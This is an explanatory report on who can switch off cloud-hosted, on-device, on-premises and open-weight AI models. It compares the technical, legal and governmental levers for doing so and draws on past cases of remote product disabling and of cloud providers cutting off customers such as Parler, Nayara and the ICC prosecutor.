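# Who can switch off an AI model: cloud-hosted, on-device and open-weight systems compared

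## What it means to switch off an AI model, and who can do it

Switching off an AI model means ending people's ability to use it. How completely anyone can do this depends mostly on where the copies are stored. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user within hours. The AI company Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led it to withdraw two of its Claude models from users worldwide. A model stored on a phone keeps working at least until the phone next connects to its maker, and a downloaded model keeps working for as long as somebody keeps the file.

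A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights, "the numerical parameters that encode what a trained model has learned" (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). To run the model, a process called inference, a computer loads the weights into memory, takes in a user's text or image, and calculates an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do this, and the calculation needs no contact with the developer. Revocation, which means ending someone's ability to use a model they could use before, therefore has to work on the weights, the computers that run them, or the user's connection to those computers.

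### Where the weights sit

A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and people use it over the internet without holding the weights. An on-device model is stored and runs on the user's own phone, laptop, car or appliance. In an on-premises deployment, a business or public body runs the model on servers it controls, which are sometimes air-gapped (they have no outside connection). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

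The term "open-weight" describes who may have a model's file, but not where the file runs. The same open-weight model can be on a student's laptop, in a hospital's server room and at a dozen cloud companies at the same time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosted versions of one open-weight model are best understood as separate services, with their own prices, speeds and reliability. Each service also has its own operator, who can switch it off without switching off the others.

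Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at public download, after which the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Models on phones and customers' servers don't fit neatly on either side of this boundary. Their weights have left the developer's premises, but usually inside software that the developer or the device maker still partly controls.

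### How the levers work

With a hosted model, a customer's program sends each request with a key that identifies the account. A server checks the key, passes the request to machines that hold the weights, and returns the answer. The provider can cancel the key, which cuts off only that account. It can stop inference for everyone by taking the weights off the serving machines or sending those machines no more requests. It can also roll back to an older version under the same name, so customers keep a service but lose the newer model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to incidents after release, also treats full shutdown as one option among several.

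*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI for four procedures: slowing a customer's access, suspending it, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. All four vendors had part of this set. Much of what they had serves routine commercial purposes. Anthropic's escalation from throttling to termination deals with breaches of its usage policy, and OpenAI's retirement notices give customers time to move. The review shows that the procedures exist, but not how fast a provider could carry them out against its entire customer base.

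A cloud company that serves someone else's model can also switch it off. Ansari found that Google's terms for Vertex AI set out revocation procedures for designated models, including Anthropic's Claude models.

The main way to switch off a model on a phone is a remote update, which the maker sends to devices already in use. The phone periodically contacts an update server, downloads anything new, checks its digital signature and installs it. An update can delete the weights, replace them, or disable the feature that uses them. It has no effect on a phone that is switched off or whose owner has turned off updates. An app store can also stop new installations by removing an app from sale, but deleting the app from phones that already have it requires an additional, stronger power.

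An air-gapped server receives no updates unless the customer carries them in, so the developer has to build in a way to switch off the model in advance. This is usually an expiring licence. The software checks a date in a signed file and will not start after that date unless the customer has a new file, which the developer can refuse to issue. When the two sides sign the contract, they in effect agree on the longest possible delay before a shutdown. This method works only if the customer does not alter the server's clock or the licence check. A written licence without a software check cannot stop the model by itself.

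Once a developer has published a model's weights, the only action left to it is takedown, which means removing the file from a site that distributes it, such as Hugging Face. Takedown does not affect existing copies. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a developer can do while it hosts a model, including monitoring use, limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. They write that the developer loses each of these abilities "with respect to that copy" once someone downloads the weights. A developer that also sells a hosted version keeps all of these controls over that version.

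Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that nobody can close an open-weight model after its release, and add that a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. The admission is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. They also describe research on encrypted weights that would run only after an authorised decryption step. This would give downloaded copies something like an expiring licence, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a frontier model.

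The table shows what each party can do to switch off each form of AI model. It describes the usual case, but contracts or product designs can change which party has which controls.

| | Developer | Cloud host | Device maker or app store | Customer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted** | Ends accounts, stops inference, rolls back or retires a version | Stops serving the model or cuts off the developer's computing | Removes apps that connect to the model | Stops sending requests; has no copy to keep | Orders the developer or host to stop |
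| **On-device** | Stops supplying the model; updates its own app | Usually nothing | Sends a remote update, disables a feature, removes an app | Deletes the model, or refuses updates and stays offline | Orders the device maker or app store to act |
| **On-premises** | Declines to renew a licence, withholds updates, demands deletion under the contract | Nothing, unless the customer rents the servers from it | Usually nothing | Shuts down the server, or leaves it running | Orders the customer to stop, or the developer not to renew |
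| **Open-weight** | Takes down its own files; enforces licence terms in court | Stops serving the model; closes accounts that run copies | Removes apps that contain the model | Deletes the copy, or keeps it | Orders distribution sites and hosts to stop; has to find private copies one by one |

### Means, right and compulsion

The technical means to stop a model, the legal right to stop it, and the power to force whoever has the means to act are three different things. Suppose a hospital runs a licensed model on its own air-gapped server. Only the hospital can turn the server off. If the hospital breaks the contract, the developer may have the right to demand that the hospital turn it off, but has no way to do so itself. A court can compel the hospital to act, but only if the court is told that the server exists.

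Under open-weight licences, the gap between a developer's right to stop a model and its ability to do so can be even wider. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) note in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it if they serve its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot cannot itself stop a copy running in an American data centre. It may have a contractual claim against the company running the model there, but it is uncertain whether a foreign court would enforce it.

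In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) similarly distinguishes "technical affordances", what someone can physically interrupt, from "interruption authority", who may do it. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, and mostly technical capacity for vehicles, robots and other systems that act on their own. These are judgements about stops that never took place, and they concern harmful systems of many kinds rather than the withdrawal of whole models. Still, they are decent evidence that the means and the right to stop a system often do not go together in practice.

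Governments also have limited power to switch off a model. As of October 2026, Perez found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation, so an official who wants a model stopped has to use powers from other areas of law or ask for voluntary cooperation. An order binds only those the government can reach, so a foreign developer with no staff, customers or assets in the country can ignore it.

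### Withdrawal and recall in European law

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Deployers are people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

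When the provider of a hosted model stops inference, it ends both new supply and existing use, so withdrawing the model is much the same as recalling it. Taking down downloadable weights withdraws the model, but no technical measure can recall the copies people already have.

The wording also fits published weights awkwardly. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a provider that asked every deployer to delete its copy would have taken a recall measure even if none replied. Both cover AI systems, whereas a file of weights alone is closer to what the Act separately defines as a general-purpose AI model. A hobbyist running a copy at home is not a deployer. The power to order a recall has to come from other parts of the Act, not from these definitions.

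### Reachable share

The reachable share, the fraction of a model's use that a given order stops, is useful for comparing the forms. It depends on who receives the order and how long after the order it is measured.

In an invented example, a model has 4,000 users, 1,000 in each form, and a government orders the developer to end all use. The developer obeys at once, and the device maker sends out an update. Of the phones, 700 connect within a day, 950 within a week and 990 within a year; the last ten never connect again. Of the on-premises users, 400 use connected servers that check their licences every day, and 600 use air-gapped servers whose licences run out between one and twelve months after the order. The 1,000 open-weight users either run their own copies or use hosting companies not named in the order.

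| Users stopped | After a day | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On-device | 700 | 950 | 990 |
| On-premises | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 4,000** | **2,100** | **2,350** | **2,990** |
| **Reachable share** | **53%** | **59%** | **75%** |

The mix of forms matters more than anything the developer does. Under the same assumptions, if 70 percent of users are on the hosted version and 10 percent are on each of the others, the share of users the order can reach after a year rises to 90 percent. If the 70 percent are on the open-weight version instead, it falls to 30 percent. Even an order that reaches 90 percent of users may miss all of its targets if it is aimed at a handful of dangerous users who have deliberately kept their own copies.

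The figure in the open-weight row is zero because the government orders only the developer to stop. Suppose that 500 of those 1,000 users rely on hosting companies inside the country, 200 on hosts abroad, and 300 on their own copies. If the government also orders the domestic hosts to stop, and they comply within the week, the share after a week rises from 59 to 71 percent, and the share after a year from 75 to 87 percent. These figures assume that none of the 500 users moves to a foreign host or downloads the model.

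Whether most users of open-weight models rely on a hosting company depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues say only that production users "often" consume open-weight models as hosted services. For the largest models, most users probably do, since Tse and colleagues note that serving them takes substantial computing power and expertise. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman drew on experience at Hugging Face to describe people who have access to large open-weight models but lack the resources to run them. Bresnick and co-authors counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offering the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

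Usage figures from hosting services cannot show what share of open-weight use is hosted. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models went from about 11 percent of the text volume on Vercel's AI Gateway, one such service, in April 2026 to 29 percent in June. Those percentages measure the open-weight share of the service's own traffic, and it cannot observe models run elsewhere. Mozilla.ai made the same objection to data from another service, OpenRouter, in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. It noted that models with fewer than 15 billion weights run well on ordinary consumer hardware, and that nobody's request logs capture that use.

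An order to hosts could stop much of the use of a large open-weight model, but perhaps very little of the use of a small one. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that a US ban would work because even bad actors need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them. That is plausible for a newcomer who wants a very large model, but much less so for someone who already has the weights and suitable machines. Ansari also points out that some networks split a single request among many unrelated computers in different countries, which leaves no single host to receive such an order. Ansari's only fallback for a copy running on a private machine with no network supervision is control over the chips.

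## Remote deletion, disabling and recall of connected products since 2009

Companies were deleting, disabling and altering products that their customers had already paid for long before anyone had to withdraw an AI model. Connected products, such as e-readers, phones, cars and tractors, fetch software or instructions from their makers over the internet or a mobile network, so whoever controls that channel keeps some power over the product after the sale.

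### Deletion and shutdown by the seller

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers, indicating that the editions were unauthorised. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to the settlement papers cited in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). One belonged to Justin Gawronski, a Michigan high school student, whose notes for a summer homework assignment became useless without the text. Gawronski, then 17, said of Kindle books, "I don't really own it", in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009).

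Gawronski sued. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had already called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles". The digital-rights group EFF thought the deletion appeared to break Amazon's own Kindle terms of service, which would mean that Amazon had no right to delete the books even though it was technically able to.

In the settlement, quoted in TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), Amazon promised not to delete or modify works remotely on devices bought and used in the United States, with four exceptions. It could still do so if the user consented, if the user asked for a refund or failed to pay, if a court or regulator ordered it, or if the change was reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network. Amazon also agreed to pay $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and it separately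 offered affected customers a restored copy or $30. Amazon would probably now need a court order to delete an unauthorised edition without the reader's consent. But every Kindle kept the deletion mechanism, which governments could still use through a court or regulatory order.

A company can disable a product that depends on a cloud service without deleting anything from it. The Revolv hub, a $299 box that let people control their lights, locks and thermostats from one app, depended on such a service. Google's smart-home company Nest bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016 it announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. The legal scholar Perzanowski (2016) points out in *FTC's Revolv investigation* that buyers had received a "lifetime subscription". Fortune (2016) reported that the announcement attracted little attention until one owner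 attacked it in an online post that April. Nest first offered to deal with customers case by case, then offered everyone a full refund.

The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether the shutdown of Revolv hubs was unfair to consumers. Its staff were concerned that reasonable buyers would not expect the seller to make their hubs unusable, and that the harm would be substantial and hard to avoid (FTC, 2016). The FTC took no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was giving refunds, but the FTC wrote in its closing letter that this did not mean no violation had occurred. The decision left open whether a company could do the same without refunding buyers.

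In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and it told most owners not to expect refunds. Moxie relied on language models in the cloud for its conversation, so the robots would stop talking when the servers shut down. Embodied released software that let technically able owners run a replacement server at home, but they had to install the necessary update while Embodied's own servers were still working.

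In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of the technology of Humane, which made a wearable assistant called the AI Pin. Humane gave customers ten days' notice that the pins would lose calls, messages and AI answers on 28 February. The hardware still worked, but those functions depended on remote servers. Humane offered refunds only on recent purchases.

### Recalls by software update

Companies also use remote control for safety. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone in autumn 2016 because batteries were catching fire. By early November, owners had returned about 85 percent of the phones, and Samsung was sending the rest an update that limited charging to 60 percent of capacity (Weiss 2016, *Samsung*). In December, Samsung said that US owners had returned more than 93 percent and announced a second update that would stop phones from charging and from working as mobile devices. Owners could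 still exchange their phones or get a refund.

Samsung could not send this update to everyone because mobile carriers controlled part of the distribution. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon, the largest US carrier, did not plan to send it because it was worried about customers with no other phone to use in an emergency. T-Mobile started distributing the update in late December, according to *T-Mobile Starts Sending Out Killer Update for Samsung Galaxy Note 7* (Pressman, 2016). We can't tell from the rise from 85 to 93 percent how much the charging limit achieved, since refunds and reminders continued throughout. The figures do suggest that Samsung recovered most of the phones by getting people to bring them back, and it used remote disabling mainly for the last few.

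A car recall can now happen entirely over the air, which means that the maker sends the repair as a remote update and no owner has to visit a garage. Tesla's recall of December 2023 concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. It went through five stages:

1. **Investigation.** The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It came to suspect that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.
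2. **Defect notice.** On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a notice covering about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It did not accept all of NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall. NHTSA can order one if a company refuses, but this takes longer and the company can fight it in court.
3. **Update.** Tesla sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver's attention. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose access to the steering feature for a time. Each car installs such an update when the owner agrees to a time.
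4. **Notice to owners.** Tesla still had to send every owner a letter, as it would have done for a faulty brake.
5. **Completion reports.** The maker regularly tells NHTSA how many of the recalled cars have received the repair. For an over-the-air recall, it can count the installations directly.

The completion rate is the share of recalled cars that have been repaired. Over-the-air recalls can have very high rates because owners don't have to take their cars anywhere. But a car counts as repaired once it has the new software, whether or not its driver pays more attention.

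In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether Tesla's repair was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes involving updated cars. It also objected that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. The following month it sent Tesla a list of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. These crashes were a reason to doubt that the update had cured the defect, but 20 crashes among two million cars can't show that it had no effect, since some would probably happen even with a good remedy.

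Waymo operates its whole robotaxi fleet, so it has fewer people to persuade. When it recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, all of them already had the corrected software. Waymo issued further recalls in 2026 and also paused its freeway rides. Because it decides which routes its cars take, it can order such a pause without the cooperation of passengers or private owners, and before a repair exists. Tesla can also limit what its cars do, but it has to send the limit to cars that other people own.

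### Locks used against thieves and customers

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) relied on a single unnamed contact for most of this account. *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (DW, 2022) offers some support, reporting that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, said publicly that the machines had been locked.

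It is less clear who sent the command. Farm Equipment (2022) credited the dealer, Agrotek, but it was summarising the CNN report, which did not identify anyone. The Drive (2022) noted that none of the reports it had seen identified the sender. The lock may not have been permanent, since the thieves had physical possession of the machines and plenty of time. CNN's contact had heard that they had found consultants to try to bypass the lock, and that they could sell the machines for parts anyway.

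Some farmers worried that a manufacturer able to disable a stolen tractor could also disable one whose owner had done nothing wrong. John Deere was already facing lawsuits over restrictions that kept owners and independent mechanics from modifying its software. DW reported that some American farmers were using pirated Ukrainian versions of that software to make their own repairs.

A dispute over trains in Poland came closer to what these farmers feared. In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, found no fault, and its contractual penalties eventually reached 2 million zloty (about €462,000). Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the operator concluded SPS lacked the skill to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found them working.

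SPS then hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector to examine the trains' control software. One of them, who uses the name q3k, wrote that it contained code to stop a train after a certain date or a period without moving, and to display false error messages. One version contained the map coordinates of independent workshops. An undocumented combination of buttons unlocked the train, but newer versions of the software removed the combination and kept the lock. Some trains had a mobile-network unit that appeared able to lock them remotely, but most of the conditions the researchers described were written into the software in advance and needed no connection.

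Such conditions can easily disable the wrong target. One version assumed that a train standing still for ten days was in a workshop, so it also immobilised trains that were simply parked. Another train, 31WE-015, locked itself every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. The researchers freed most of the affected trains by changing stored settings. Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that they left 31WE-015 as it was because freeing it meant changing the program itself, and the train would then have needed new safety certification. An expiring licence on an air-gapped AI server also works by a condition set beforehand, but the customer knows the date and has agreed to it.

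Newag (2025) calls the accusation an obvious absurdity and a lie. It says that maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and that its reputation depends on reliable trains. It has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But in its lawsuit against SPS and the researchers, which demanded almost 6 million zloty for copyright infringement, Newag stated that they had not installed any modified software. This makes it very hard to argue that the researchers planted the locks. Poland's computer emergency response team also found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

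Polish antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the case, according to Rolling Stock World. According to q3k's talk *We've not been trained for this*, there were six official investigations by December 2024, two of them criminal, and operators had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took Newag ten minutes. The evidence that the locks existed is strong, but it is for investigators and the courts to establish who ordered them and whether the purpose was to win repair work.

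In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested an electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older Dutch bus in an isolated space inside a mountain. The Dutch bus could not receive remote updates. Yutong could access its bus over a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics, and this access included the system that managed the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but found no sign that it had done so. Ruter could cut the connection by removing the SIM card, but it would then also lose remote updates and diagnostics.

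### What carries over to AI models

Remote recall works best when a product regularly connects to its maker and runs only software that the maker has signed. Many AI models on phones meet both conditions while they remain inside the original app or operating system. Downloaded weights usually meet neither. Weights can also be copied, so while a thief who unlocks a stolen tractor has one working tractor, someone who removes a lock from a set of weights can give unlocked copies to anyone.

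A hosted model is closer to Moxie or Waymo's fleet, because the provider can stop it without accessing anyone's device, and customers can't prevent this by refusing an update. This is useful if the model turns out to be dangerous, but customers have no more protection against a mistaken shutdown or a bankrupt provider than Humane's customers had.

A digital signature shows who sent an instruction, but not whether the reason was good. Amazon could use the same channel to delete a book by mistake, remove harmful code or obey a court. A government that wants a product disabled can pressure the company that holds the signing key, so Ruter had reason to care about a power that Yutong had never used. Rules like those in the Kindle settlement can make misuse less likely if somebody can enforce them against the company and any government giving it orders.

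Tesla's recall is also relevant to AI models that developers repair rather than withdraw. A developer can replace a hosted model for every user at once and report that the update is complete, even if users soon find another way to get the behaviour the update was supposed to prevent. Someone has to test the new version and keep monitoring how people use it to find out whether the repair worked.

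## Cloud companies that cut off customers, 2010 to 2025

A cloud company rents out computing, storage or software over the internet, and it can take a customer's website, email or files offline by disabling their account. Businesses use hosted AI models in the same way, often through the same suppliers, so earlier disputes over cloud services are a useful guide to what happens when a supplier drops a customer.

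### WikiLeaks and Parler

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of US State Department cables, and attackers flooded its Swedish host with traffic. WikiLeaks moved its site to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman's homeland security committee contacted Amazon and reportedly asked whether it planned to take the site down, according to Netcraft. Amazon stopped hosting the site the next day. The site was unavailable for hours, Associated Press (2010) reported, and WikiLeaks moved it back to Sweden.

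Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to drop WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service by publishing documents it had no rights to, and could not have redacted 250,000 documents carefully enough to protect the people in them. Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reprinted the statement and replied that works of the US government have no copyright. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported that Lieberman praised the decision and called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same. The timing makes political pressure a plausible explanation, but there is no proof that Amazon would otherwise have kept the site.

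Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had more than 15 million users when AWS suspended it in January 2021. AWS had received complaints since November about posts that encouraged violence, and over several weeks it sent Parler 98 examples. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January, Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores. On 9 January AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS did not believe Parler's plan to moderate posts with volunteers would work. It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. BuzzFeed News, which first published the email, reported that Amazon employees had called for a ban.

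Parler sued on 11 January and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would make AWS restore the service while the case continued. Its main argument was that AWS owed it 30 days to put things right. The contract had four relevant parts:

- **Section 4.2** required Parler to ensure that its own content and its users' content complied with AWS's policies.
- **Section 6** let AWS suspend the service "immediately upon notice" if it determined that Parler was in breach.
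- **Section 7.2(b)(i)** let either side end the contract if the other had not fixed a material breach within 30 days of being told about it.
- **Section 7.2(b)(ii)** let AWS end the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend under section 6.

Parler relied on the 30-day clause but did not address the faster clause that followed it. It also didn't deny that some posts broke AWS's policy, and it acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington therefore found that Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021). The 30-day period was of little use to a customer in breach, because AWS could choose the faster clause.

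To get the injunction, Parler also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Parler said it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that this might be irreparable harm, but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She also held that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent posts so soon after the riot.

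Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to suppress a competitor, but it had no evidence of any agreement, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Free-speech law was not at issue because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Rothstein did not dismiss the lawsuit, and Parler later brought a second one in state court. According to MyNorthwest, Parler sought damages in the second suit and no longer asked AWS to resume hosting.

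Before Amazon cut off Parler, the site's chief executive, John Matze, predicted an outage of up to a week. He said Parler had prepared by never relying on Amazon's proprietary tools, according to The Washington Times (2021). The outage lasted five weeks. Matze later said instead that the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and that Amazon's action had put off other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Several hosting companies turned Parler down because they feared bad publicity or a cyberattack, according to The New York Times (2021).

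SkySilk, a small company near Los Angeles, put Parler back online on 15 February. NPR's *After Weeks Of Being Offline, Parler Finds A New Web Host* (2021) reported that the site was slow, closed to new users and apparently not working on phones. Parler's board had fired Matze in the meantime. Under the company's new rules, an algorithm and human moderators would look for posts that threatened or incited violence. AWS later told Congress that Parler had always had other places to go. Parler did find another host, but only after five weeks offline, which is a long time for a social network.

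### Cut-offs under sanctions

Sanctions can force a supplier to cut off customers who have broken none of its rules. In October 2019 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, told its users in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts on 28 October, giving them about three weeks to download their files. The US executive order that Adobe cited targeted Venezuela's government, but Adobe read it as barring service to anyone in the country. Adobe first said the order also ruled out refunds, then changed its position. On the day of the deadline it announced that the US government had given it a licence to continue, and it kept serving Venezuelan users.

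After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the large software companies mostly stopped new business first. Microsoft and Adobe suspended new sales in Russia, and AWS stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus. Adobe also ended access to its cloud products for media outlets controlled by the Russian government. Many other existing customers kept their services until the European Union restricted the supply of business and design software. In March 2024 Microsoft warned Russian companies that they would lose access to many of its cloud products.

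Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft cut off its employees' Outlook email and Teams. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara said Microsoft was also blocking access to Nayara's own data, although it had fully paid for its licences.

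Nayara, an Indian customer of the American company Microsoft, argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off. Microsoft had acted on what Nayara called a "unilateral interpretation" of European sanctions. Because a multinational supplier has staff and assets in many countries, it may feel bound to apply one government's rules to a customer in another country.

Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for temporary email and asked the Delhi High Court for interim relief under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect a party while a dispute goes to arbitration. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing, on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew its petition. Thyagarajan explained in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the judge left Nayara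 free to return to court if there was further trouble. Reports differ on when the outage began, but it lasted at most the 12 days between the sanctions and the restoration.

The court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off Nayara, and it is unclear whether the lawsuit made Microsoft restore service. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), so it may have received some reassurance from the EU. The sanctions remained in force, and they also harmed Nayara in ways unrelated to software. Nayara had to scale back its refinery because it was short of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported.

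### The ICC prosecutor's email

It is less clear who cut off Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions that generally barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May, ICC staff said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025).

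Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but did not say who had disconnected Khan. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June. Both versions could be true, since the ICC staff were referring to one person's account and Microsoft to service for the whole court.

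In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that ending Khan's access was the ICC's decision, not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which members can use their email. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct this evidence and apologised for an "inaccuracy", according to a summary of The Register's report in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Given the correction, Microsoft probably had a direct part in the disconnection, though the public evidence doesn't establish exactly what it did.

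In April 2025, shortly before the story broke, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise did not cover a sanction on one official, so Microsoft could stop serving Khan without breaking it.

By the end of 2025, the United States had also sanctioned eight ICC judges and two deputy prosecutors, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The switch would make the court's email and documents less dependent on an American supplier, but would not affect other consequences of the sanctions, such as Khan's frozen bank accounts.

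### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit after many people had asked it to. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Employees, shareholders and members of the public had been raising concerns about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

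The investigators used Microsoft's own business records rather than the customer's files, which Microsoft treats as private. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI services. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer." Microsoft continued to sell other services to Israel's defence ministry and to help protect the country against cyberattacks.

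Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft did not make clear whether this came before or after it disabled the services. The summary also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If the ministry did move it, Microsoft ended its own involvement but may have done little to stop the surveillance. Critics who want a supplier to enforce its rules this way have to accept that it will sometimes use the same power against customers they sympathise with.

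### Who decided, and how customers recovered

| Customer | Who decided | Notice | Time without the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WikiLeaks, 2010** | Amazon, a day after Senate staff contacted it | None reported | Hours |
| **Adobe users in Venezuela, 2019** | Adobe, on its reading of US sanctions | About three weeks | None, because a US licence arrived |
| **Parler, 2021** | Amazon | About a day, after weeks of complaints | Five weeks |
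| **Karim Khan, 2025** | Disputed between Microsoft and the ICC | Microsoft and the court had been in contact since February | No restoration reported; Khan changed provider |
| **Nayara, 2025** | Microsoft, on its reading of EU sanctions | None, by Nayara's account | At most 12 days |
| **Israeli military unit, 2025** | Microsoft, after an outside investigation | Not public | No restoration reported; data reportedly due to move |

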